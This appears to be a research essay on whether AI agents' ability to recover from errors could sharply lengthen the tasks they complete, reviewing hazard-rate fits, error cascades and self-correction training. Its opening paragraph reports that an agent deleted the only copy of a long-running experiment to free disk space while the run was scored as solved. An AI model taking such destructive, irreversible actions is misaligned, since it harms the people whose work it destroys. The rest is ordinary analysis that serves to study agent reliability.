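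An agent can also do irreversible damage in a run that is scored as a success. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' data ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. At the average run lengths they report, that is about one irreversible action per 1,600 steps. If every such action counted as a fatal error, the 50% horizon could not exceed about 1,100 steps, however well the agents repaired their other errors, and benchmarks that check only the final result would not detect this limit.

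### The "no-recovery bottleneck"

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026), a review of 27 papers and 19 benchmarks, concludes that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. According to an article by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the review proposes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which agents rarely catch an early mistake and back out of it, so long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict. TinyFish notes that the review did not measure this proposed mechanism.

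The phrase probably comes from Pushkin and Abbé, who used it in a narrower sense four months earlier. In their puzzles, each move came from a separate model call without any history, so later calls could not detect an earlier mistake. The bottleneck resulted from this design and is not a measured recovery rate for agents that can see their earlier actions and run tests.

Their result exposes a difficult choice about how much history to keep. Removing old steps from the context protects a model from self-conditioning, as it did in the running-sum task. But if an agent at step 300 of the migration no longer has a record of step 12, it will struggle to discover why customers are missing. A short note that the agent converted the codes to lower case might preserve the useful information without the faulty work that followed, though even a summary did some harm in Recovery-Bench.

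### Do errors cause more than one new error?

In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, by 37 percentage points on SWE-bench and 53 on Terminal-Bench. If errors affected only the next step, each would cause about 0.4 or 0.5 new errors, well below the threshold of one. But this estimate can't exceed one, because each step counts as at most one error. It also misses delayed effects, such as a wrong assumption at step 12 that spoils a query at step 200. And it overstates the influence of errors if some tasks are hard throughout, since wrong steps then occur together without causing each other.

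In failed runs, the share of errors not caused by an earlier error fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 39% in the last third. In the simple model where errors cause errors, this share eventually settles at 1 − b/d if agents are below the threshold and keeps falling towards zero if they are above it. If the share settled at 39%, each error would cause about 0.6 new ones.

The runs averaged about 30 steps on the two main benchmarks, which was too short to show whether the percentage of fresh errors would level off. In the simple model, with the figures used earlier, an agent below the threshold (d = 0.06) would have about 47% fresh errors between steps 20 and 30, and an agent above it (d = 0.04) would have about 41%. An uncertainty of a few percentage points is therefore enough to hide which side of the threshold an agent is on. The measurements also relied on two language models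 to judge which mistakes were fresh, and their judgments agreed only moderately well.

Agents can also fail late in a task for reasons other than earlier errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the study made them longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate, including cases where an agent forgot a constraint from its instructions. For example, an agent told to keep an old database can forget that instruction even if every earlier step was correct. Better repair of earlier errors would not prevent this, although the agent might recover by rereading its instructions.

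An experiment could measure the effect of errors more directly by copying an agent's run partway through, inserting an error into one copy, and letting both continue for several hundred steps. The difference in later errors would show how many the inserted error caused, without the confusion of comparing hard tasks with easy ones. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with running totals. Bang and colleagues inserted errors into real software, but they measured whether agents restored an earlier state and did not count the errors that followed.

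## What success rates at different task lengths show about recovery

The largest existing body of evidence on recovery is METR's record of tens of thousands of agent runs, on tasks that take people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. This evidence is less direct than a test that copies a run and inserts an error. If errors accumulate, an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of work, should rise as a task goes on. If the agent corrects errors as fast as it makes them, the hazard rate should stay level or fall. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of recovery in how steeply success rates decline as tasks get longer.

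### A half-life for each agent

The simplest proposal came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

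An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one in four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula has only one adjustable number per agent, so it makes testable predictions. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. If horizons double every seven months, an agent's 80% horizon should reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did.

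Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth as long as 50% horizons, so the first prediction was somewhat off. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. Li and colleagues cite METR's March 2026 figures for the same model, which were about 55 and 20 minutes, making the 80% horizon slightly more than a third of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) had found a mistake in its curve-fitting that made every curve too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons, which may explain the change.

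Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors also fails at a constant rate. Repairing a larger share lengthens the half-life but doesn't otherwise change how success rates fall with task length.

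The constant-hazard formula did not fit people. The professionals METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square it. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but also that the curve might look this way because it combines people of different ability.

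### A hazard rate that appears to fall

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

P(success) = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

Here τ sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

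Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. The following success rates show how much k matters for agents with the same 50% horizon. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with β = 1.

| Curve | A tenth of the horizon | At the horizon | Ten times the horizon | A hundred times the horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weibull, k = 1 | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
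| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

With the horizon fixed, a low k raises success rates on very long tasks and lowers them on short ones, so it is neither better nor worse overall. Hamilton found the low values encouraging because they suggest that agents overcome problems as they work instead of accumulating errors. Less encouragingly, k had no clear relation to model size or ability. Better models had a lower hazard at every length, but their hazard did not fall any faster. By February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same overall scale as humans, but k was still lower for humans. Hamilton thought this might mean that people correct their errors better.

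Ord accepted the correction within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the deciding evidence was a k significantly below 1 for every model. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 remained puzzling. Ord had expected its k to be close to the human value because it had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. The estimate was instead similar to those of other agents, perhaps because there is too little data on any one model.

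The Weibull curve is not well established. It fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven language models and worse for seven others. The two curves are nearly identical between success rates of 20% and 80% but differ greatly outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length the logistic curve gives. There isn't enough data to choose between them. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, while measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to a note by Thomas Kwa for METR (2026).

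### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A curve can have a falling hazard even if the agent never recovers from errors. Suppose an agent never repairs anything, and half of its tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, while half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. After five hours, 61% of the runs on easy tasks have survived, compared with 0.7% of the runs on hard tasks. Nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average hazard has fallen to 0.11 per hour.

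This agent has a 50% horizon of 1.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The ratio between them, about one quarter, is within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. On tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, the agent succeeds 8% of the time, slightly more often than the Weibull curve gives for k = 0.6. Someone who saw only these success rates might conclude that the agent gets more reliable the longer it works.

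Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025, but did not return to it when accepting Hamilton's result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve and tasks differ only in overall difficulty, the k fitted to the whole suite is a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls a little during each task, stays constant, or rises steeply. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because they can all produce exactly the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with a constant hazard in each, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the leading models.

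Tasks of equal length seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often an agent's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed. If length alone determined the chance of success, this would have happened for about 60% of agent-task pairs, but it happened for 83%. Some of the excess could come from runs that share a technical fault, but the simplest explanation is that an agent finds some two-hour tasks easy and others impossible.

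Recovery may be one reason hazards differ between tasks. An agent can repair more of its errors in a database migration with thorough tests than in one without, so the hazard is lower from start to finish. This effect of recovery would not mean that the agent recovers better at step 390 than at step 12, which is what Hamilton took a low k to mean.

### Two runs at the same task

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the information that the curve lacks. The agent in the example succeeds at 64% of one-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 40% of the time. Because half the tasks are easy and half are hard, both succeed 48% of the time. This is also the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, working through the same hour twice is as risky as working for two hours.

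If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first. Two separate one-hour runs are then safer than one two-hour run, and the chance that both succeed matches the success rate on tasks shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, it matches the success rate on longer ones. Zhao's formula for this is

P(two successes at length t) = P(one success at length 2^(1/k) × t)

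where k now describes the hazard within each task. The formula makes it possible to estimate k without knowing how many tasks are easy or hard.

Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard. No model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the falling-hazard side in any of the main analyses. For some leading models, the results suggested a rising hazard. GPT-5 was as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a task of about 74 minutes, with an interval from 65 to 87 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the matching task would be 120 minutes long.

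Runs that METR launched together might succeed or fail together for technical reasons, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. In the older data, the whole interval was on the side of a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer data, this was true for three of the five models with enough such runs. Zhao also analyzed all pairs of runs, including those from the same batch, but only on tasks whose lengths were measured from human attempts rather than estimated. In that analysis, the result disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer data.

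The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't test this because it never includes the same task at two lengths. If each added hour of human work makes a task more than proportionally harder for an agent, the hazard will appear to rise even though the agent's failure rate doesn't increase as it works. Zhao's result is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that agents recover more as they go than for the claim that their errors compound.

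### What human time leaves out

All these analyses treat the time a human needs as if it were time during which an agent might fail. But tasks that take longer also tend to be harder in other ways. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a METR researcher, offers five explanations for the decline in success:

- Longer tasks are less well defined and need more judgment. A one-minute task might be a simple database query, while an eight-hour one involves many choices about design.
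- They need more specialized knowledge, though the researcher doubts that this explains much on METR's tasks, since models know the relevant fields well.
- They take more steps, so there are more chances for a random failure.
- They take models further from the conditions of their training, and give self-conditioning more time to set in.
- They require the agent to manage its time and resources, for example by giving up on an approach that isn't working.

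Only the explanations about random failures and self-conditioning concern errors that build up over a run. An agent that lacks the judgment for an eight-hour task may be certain to fail from the start, however well it corrects its errors. The researcher thinks random failures are part of the explanation, but notes that they can't explain why horizons differ so much between kinds of work. In Kwa's note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software, partly because models have poor vision.

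Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length between two and 30 minutes, and this also affects k. An agent whose success rate hardly changes over that range will seem to have a hazard close to zero there, as if it had stopped making mistakes.

A few failures on very easy tasks can also distort the curve, making it flatter and k lower. Alexander Barry of METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 80% horizon went from roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth, though the results on longer tasks had not changed.

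Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. If some tasks labeled as one hour really take three hours and others take 20 minutes, success falls more gradually with the labeled length than with the true length. Barry also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model, so the differences in k between models may be mostly noise. This is consistent with Hamilton finding no trend.

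The human value of 0.37 is the least reliable. METR paid people bonuses for success and speed, which gave them a reason to guess quickly or leave a task for one that paid better. Others lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for no clear reason. People can fail in these ways on short tasks as well as long ones, and failures on short tasks flatten the curve. The data gave humans a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered that horizon artificially low and warned against comparing it directly with the figures for models. The human curve also combines many people, whereas each agent has its own curve. Humans and agents may well differ in k, but these data are weak evidence that better error correction causes the difference.

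### A success curve that levels off

Crossing a threshold would change the curve in a way that k cannot describe. In the earlier model where errors cause more errors, the success rate of an agent above the threshold would fall at first and then stay near 70%, while the success rate of an agent below it would keep falling towards zero.

Every Weibull curve falls to zero eventually, whatever the value of k, and so does METR's logistic curve. Researchers who fit only these curves would get a finite horizon even for an agent that had none. To look for a plateau, they could add a third number, c, for the level at which success stops falling:

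P(success) = c + (1 − c) × exp(−(t/τ)^k)

The 50% horizon is unlimited only if c, the success rate at which the agent levels off, is at least 50%. An agent that levels off at 30% has an unlimited 20% horizon but a finite 50% horizon.

Fatal errors make the plateau temporary. With one fatal error per 100,000 steps, the agent's success rate would still be about 67% after 5,000 steps but would eventually drop below one half. A test would therefore need tasks long enough for the effect of ordinary errors to level off, but not so long that fatal errors dominate. The tasks would also need to be of one kind. If an agent can do a third of the tasks in a mixed suite perfectly at any length and fails the rest, its success rate will level off at one third even if its ability to recover has no threshold.

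None of the available data clearly show a plateau. METR's suite in early 2026 had no tasks over 30 hours, and Barry writes that this leaves the far end of the curve essentially unconstrained. A task ten times as long as a 27-hour horizon would take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Older models had much shorter horizons, about four minutes for GPT-4, so the suite has tasks long enough to reveal a plateau in their results. Kwa and colleagues found that the logistic curve, which has no plateau, fitted the models of that period fairly well. But those agents often repeated a failed action until they ran out of attempts, so nobody would expect them to have crossed a threshold.

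On a Weibull curve with k = 0.37, success falls from 20% at ten times the horizon to 9% at thirty times. More tasks would help distinguish that decline from a plateau at 20%, but it would take roughly 150 different tasks at each length.

The results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) look a little like a plateau. The paper reports 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four ranges of length. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, stayed at 79% or above on the very long tasks. However, each range contained different tasks, so the very long ones may have been easier for their length. The averages also combine strong and weak models, which flattens the curve in the same way as combining easy and hard tasks. The paper emphasizes the opposite pattern in individual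 models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its hazard had been constant, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%.

A better test would use the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests stopping a task at successive points, running each version many times, and inserting errors to separate recovery from difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) ran a simpler version with nine models and artificial tasks, such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain one link at a time. Each task repeated the same kind of step between 2 and 32 times. Steady exponential decay fit the results best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

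Success rates fell most steeply on the chain task. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. At a constant hazard, it would have succeeded 76% of the time at 16 steps, but its actual rate was 13%. Across the longer runs, accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This looks like a rising hazard, although the agents may not have been making new mistakes any faster if an early mistake also made later answers wrong.

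Mittal concludes that collapse on long enough tasks is a mathematical certainty, because no model reached perfect accuracy on each step. This conclusion holds only if agents can't repair their errors, and the agents tested rarely repaired theirs. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all far weaker than current ones, and some of the tasks made mistakes hard to notice. In one task, a single wrong edit to a string of letters made every later result wrong.

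## Whether the ability to recover improves gradually

The models in Mittal's tests rarely repaired their errors, but they were old and weak, and newer models repair more of theirs. There could be a threshold even if this improvement is gradual. Slightly better recovery each month could lengthen the task horizon very quickly if the same small gain matters far more at one level of ability than at another. We need experiments to measure how recovery has improved so far, but we can mostly calculate how a steady improvement would affect the horizon.

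### Failed runs, old and new

The failed runs by GPT-4 and o1 that Kwa and colleagues compared are direct evidence that agents respond to mistakes better than they used to. The researchers gave each run one label:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated an action that did not work | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up early or submitted unchecked work | 8 | 16 |
| Made a mistake in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
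| Chose a poor plan or the wrong tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A gap as large as 12 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. But o1's failures came from harder tasks, where an agent may run out of ideas before it gets stuck on a command. The sample also leaves out successful runs, where most successful repairs would be.

METR also had contractors read every model's runs on five groups of tasks where newer models did much better. Early models usually failed to correct even trivial mistakes, and recovery improved from GPT-4o onward. The comparison uses the same tasks for every model, but METR chose those tasks because performance on them had improved.

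The closest later equivalent is *SheetMind* (2025), which ran one spreadsheet-editing system with three OpenAI models on the same 221 tasks. The share of failures in which the agent never finished fell from 59% with GPT-3.5 to 42% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with GPT-5. The share of failures that ended with wrong values in the spreadsheet rose across the same three models, from 24% to 28% and 34%.

The second trend disappears when the results are converted into numbers of tasks. Endless runs fell from more than 70 to about 26, while each model left wrong values in roughly 30 tasks, so nearly all the visible progress was in not getting stuck. GPT-5 could still be better at avoiding silent errors than these totals suggest, because some tasks that GPT-3.5 never finished may have become wrong answers with GPT-5.

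Recovery rates for 2026 models also depend heavily on whether an error is visible. In *LH-Bench* (2026), agents turning visual designs into working code recovered from 71% of errors with Claude Opus 4.6, 74% with GPT-5.2 and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the errors were failed tool calls. Agents recovered from more than 85% of the errors that a compiler or similar tool described precisely, but from 17% of those with ambiguous signs of a configuration problem.

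*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. When an agent on a desktop task visibly recognized its error, it usually recovered within two steps.

Agents did far worse on silent errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of the errors it faced, and no other model corrected more than 3%.

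These figures understate what the models can do, because some of those errors had no possible fix and the researchers could find no fix for others. The figures also don't establish a trend across generations. GPT-5.4-mini, an older model, corrected no errors, but it is also small. Size doesn't explain the results either, since Gemma-4-31B corrected more errors than the much larger Qwen3-235B.

### Teaching a model to revise its answers

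Showing a model examples of corrections was not enough to train it to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 52.6% of a set of maths problems right. When they asked it to look for a mistake and rewrite its answer if necessary, its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

Researchers first trained a model on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The best version gained only 1.8 points from revision. The examples contained mistakes the model had made before this training, but the trained model made different ones. DAgger addresses the same problem in imitation learning. The model had also learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it almost unchanged.

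Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the first of these problems, but ordinary reinforcement learning still produced a model that rarely changed its answer. The researchers therefore designed a method in two stages, called SCoRe. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It can't do well just by improving its first attempt. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

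α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Correcting a wrong answer earns extra reward, and spoiling a right one costs the same amount.

The researchers used this method on Gemini 1.5 Flash for maths and on the older Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming:

| Test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
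|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, before training | 53% | 41% | 10% | 30% |
| Maths, after training | 60% | 64% | 15% | 2% |
| Programming, before training | 54% | 57% | 17% | 9% |
| Programming, after training | 52% | 65% | 32% | 6% |

On maths problems, revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. About 14 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On programming problems, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. An agent on a long task needs to correct its mistakes and avoid spoiling correct work, but the recovery rate counts only the corrections.

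Both parts of the method mattered, since revision improved maths scores by only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. The training covered only one round of revision, and the model had no tools or outside feedback, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a bad query 200 steps later.

### Where rechecking comes from

A few months later, DeepSeek-R1-Zero appeared to have learned to recheck its work without anyone teaching it to. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

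During training, R1-Zero began to reconsider what it had written, often after a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes performance as improving continuously throughout training, although the name suggests a sudden discovery.

R1-Zero's ability to correct itself may not have been new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

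*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on maths rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the cases.

In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, the word became common after training on data that included worked reasoning. It appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of training and 4.03 times after the second, which used that data. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12.

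A model can write "wait" without finding anything wrong, so Kou and colleagues also inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences of an inserted error 47% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% of the time after it. The rate after correct steps rose only from 20% to 25%.

In this model, the habit of rechecking came from training data, and reinforcement learning made it a better response to real errors. But when reinforcement learning came after training on reasoning examples, the model's ability to tell errors from correct steps barely changed.

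### Training agents on their own failures

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks. They located the step that caused each failure and put the same agent back into its own run 0 to 25 steps later, without telling it that anything was wrong. GPT 5.5 did best, but even with three attempts it completed at most 25.5% of the tasks from any of these points.

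General ability did not ensure that an agent noticed its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% from a clean start and noticed between 14% and 26%.

To train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to recover, the researchers gave it failed runs with hints about what had gone wrong. They kept the continuations that an automatic check confirmed as successful, removed the hints, and trained the model on 8,577 of these recoveries. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs.

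| | Before training | Trained on successes | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noticed the error in its own failed run | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Completed a task from a clean start | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

The control makes it likely that practice at recovery caused most of the gain. However, the model improved far more at noticing errors than at repairing them, and full recovery stayed rare. When it resumed immediately after the error, its success rate rose from 1.2% before the training to 4.7% after it. When it resumed 20 or more steps later, it completed no tasks before or after the training.

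### Steps in training and smooth growth in horizons

Each of these methods produced a clear gain when researchers introduced it. Self-conditioning in Qwen3 models also changed abruptly, disappearing in the versions trained to reason. The length of task that agents can complete has grown much more smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, though it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

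In early 2025 there was reason to expect a larger jump, because developers were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, as he recounts in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Instead, the doubling time for horizons shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days, without a very large jump. The latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues is about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days).

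Developers combine many small changes, each of which may help with only some kinds of error, so recovery could improve smoothly overall even if each change brings a sudden gain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents could keep growth fast, or could speed it up only until developers have used up the easiest gains. Hamilton's analysis found no trend in k as models improved, so it gives no evidence that the risk of failure develops differently during a task in better models.

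### When steady gains give steady growth

A simple model can account for horizon growth without giving recovery a special role. It treats a task as a random set of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and assumes that the agent fails at a fraction q of the pool even after retrying and repairing what it can. The 50% horizon is then about 0.693/q subtasks. If q halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months.

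The model needs a reason for q to fall at a constant rate. One guess is that q follows a power law in the amount of relevant training data D:

q = A × D^(−a)

where A and a are constants. Suppose a is 0.5 and developers use nine times as much relevant data each year. Then q falls to a third of its value every year, and the horizon triples. The same law predicts slower growth if developers can no longer expand their data as quickly. It describes a pattern more than it explains one, because nobody knows why the power law should hold or how to count the relevant data for a given task.

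Better recovery is consistent with this pattern. If an agent is equally likely to repair any error it makes, the length of task agents can complete doubles each time the share of errors left unrepaired halves, so it grows at a steady rate if those halvings come at regular intervals.

### When steady gains give a jump

The result is different if unrepaired errors cause new ones. In the earlier model, an agent makes 0.01 errors per step when it has no unrepaired errors, each unrepaired error adds 0.05 more per step, and one step in 100,000 contains a fatal error. Suppose developers shorten the time errors stay unrepaired by a tenth every quarter. The last column shows an agent that starts with the same horizon but has a fixed chance of repair, and the share of errors it fails to repair also falls by a tenth every quarter.

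| Quarter | Steps until repair | New errors caused by each error | Horizon if errors cause errors | Horizon with a fixed chance of repair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30.0 | 1.50 | 145 | 145 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 1.35 | 170 | 160 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 1.22 | 210 | 180 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 0.98 | 810 | 220 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 0.89 | 26,000 | 245 |
| 6 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 37,000 | 275 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.72 | 44,000 | 305 |

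The agent's repair speed improves at a constant rate, but the length of task it can complete grows by 17% in the first quarter and becomes 32 times as long in the fifth. So gradual improvement in recovery is not evidence against a threshold.

The jump would probably look gradual on a real benchmark. Agents might pass the threshold on well-tested code years before they pass it on work with ambiguous feedback, so a horizon measured across both would bend upward slowly. Recovery rates in *LH-Bench* were 85% with precise error messages and 17% with ambiguous ones, which suggests that the differences between kinds of work are large.

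### Jumps that come from the way people measure

Researchers have had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities", which language models seem to lack until they reach a certain size. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

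Similarly, if an agent's rate of unrepaired errors in the database migration halves three times, from 1% of steps to 0.125%, its chance of finishing all 400 steps rises from 2% to 61%. Someone who tested agents only on this migration would see a breakthrough, but on METR's chart the same agent's horizon would double three times and stay on a straight line.

Jason Wei, who led the work that popularized the term "emergent abilities", replied that for some tasks only the fully correct answer matters. A sum with most of its digits right is still wrong, and a company would consider a migration that lost some of its customers' payments a failure. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even with smoother scoring, some abilities stayed at chance level until a model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain value. Scoring therefore explains some jumps but perhaps not all.

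A recovery threshold would be a real change in behaviour, because whether errors accumulate does not depend on the scale of a chart. Schaeffer's argument is still a good reason to look for an underlying quantity that changes smoothly. In the threshold model, that quantity is the number of new errors each error causes.

### The weakest link

Recovery may also improve unevenly, because it takes several steps whose success rates multiply. A large improvement in one step can have little effect on the overall recovery rate while another step still often fails.

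Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and 99.5% of its errors are reversible. It notices half of those and repairs 90% of the ones it notices. Its horizon is about 125 steps. If developers raise the repair rate to 99.5% and backups make 99.9% of errors reversible, the horizon grows by only about a tenth, to 138 steps. If the agent then learns to notice 99% of its errors, the horizon rises to about 4,350 steps, roughly seven times the 610 it would have reached without the earlier improvements.

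There is some evidence that removing one obstacle to recovery exposes another. Dokme and colleagues tested 12 models on 38 customer-service errors, first giving them no help, then telling them that an error existed, and then telling them where it was. Eleven of the models corrected nothing under any of these conditions. When the researchers also explained the error and how to deal with it, the same 11 models made 38 corrections. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors but completed none of the recoveries, because it never achieved what the user had asked for.

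Better information helps agents recover from some kinds of failure but not others. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, found that giving agents documentation raised the rate of recovery from wrong parameters by about 21 percentage points. Agents that had left part of a task undone recovered in 0% of cases, with or without documentation.

One weak skill can limit how long a task an agent can complete, but this horizon jumps only if the skill itself improves quickly. In the example, going from noticing 50% of errors to 99% means halving the share of missed errors between five and six times. If each halving took four months, the horizon would at most double every four months, and the whole improvement would take almost two years. The change would be sudden if a new tool or training method brought the whole improvement in one release.

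### Measurements that would give warning

Measuring how many new errors each error causes would give the earliest warning of a threshold. In the table, this number falls by a tenth every quarter, so someone who had measured it from the start could have predicted the jump a year ahead. Researchers could estimate it by inserting errors into copies of long runs, using the same tasks and errors for each generation of models.

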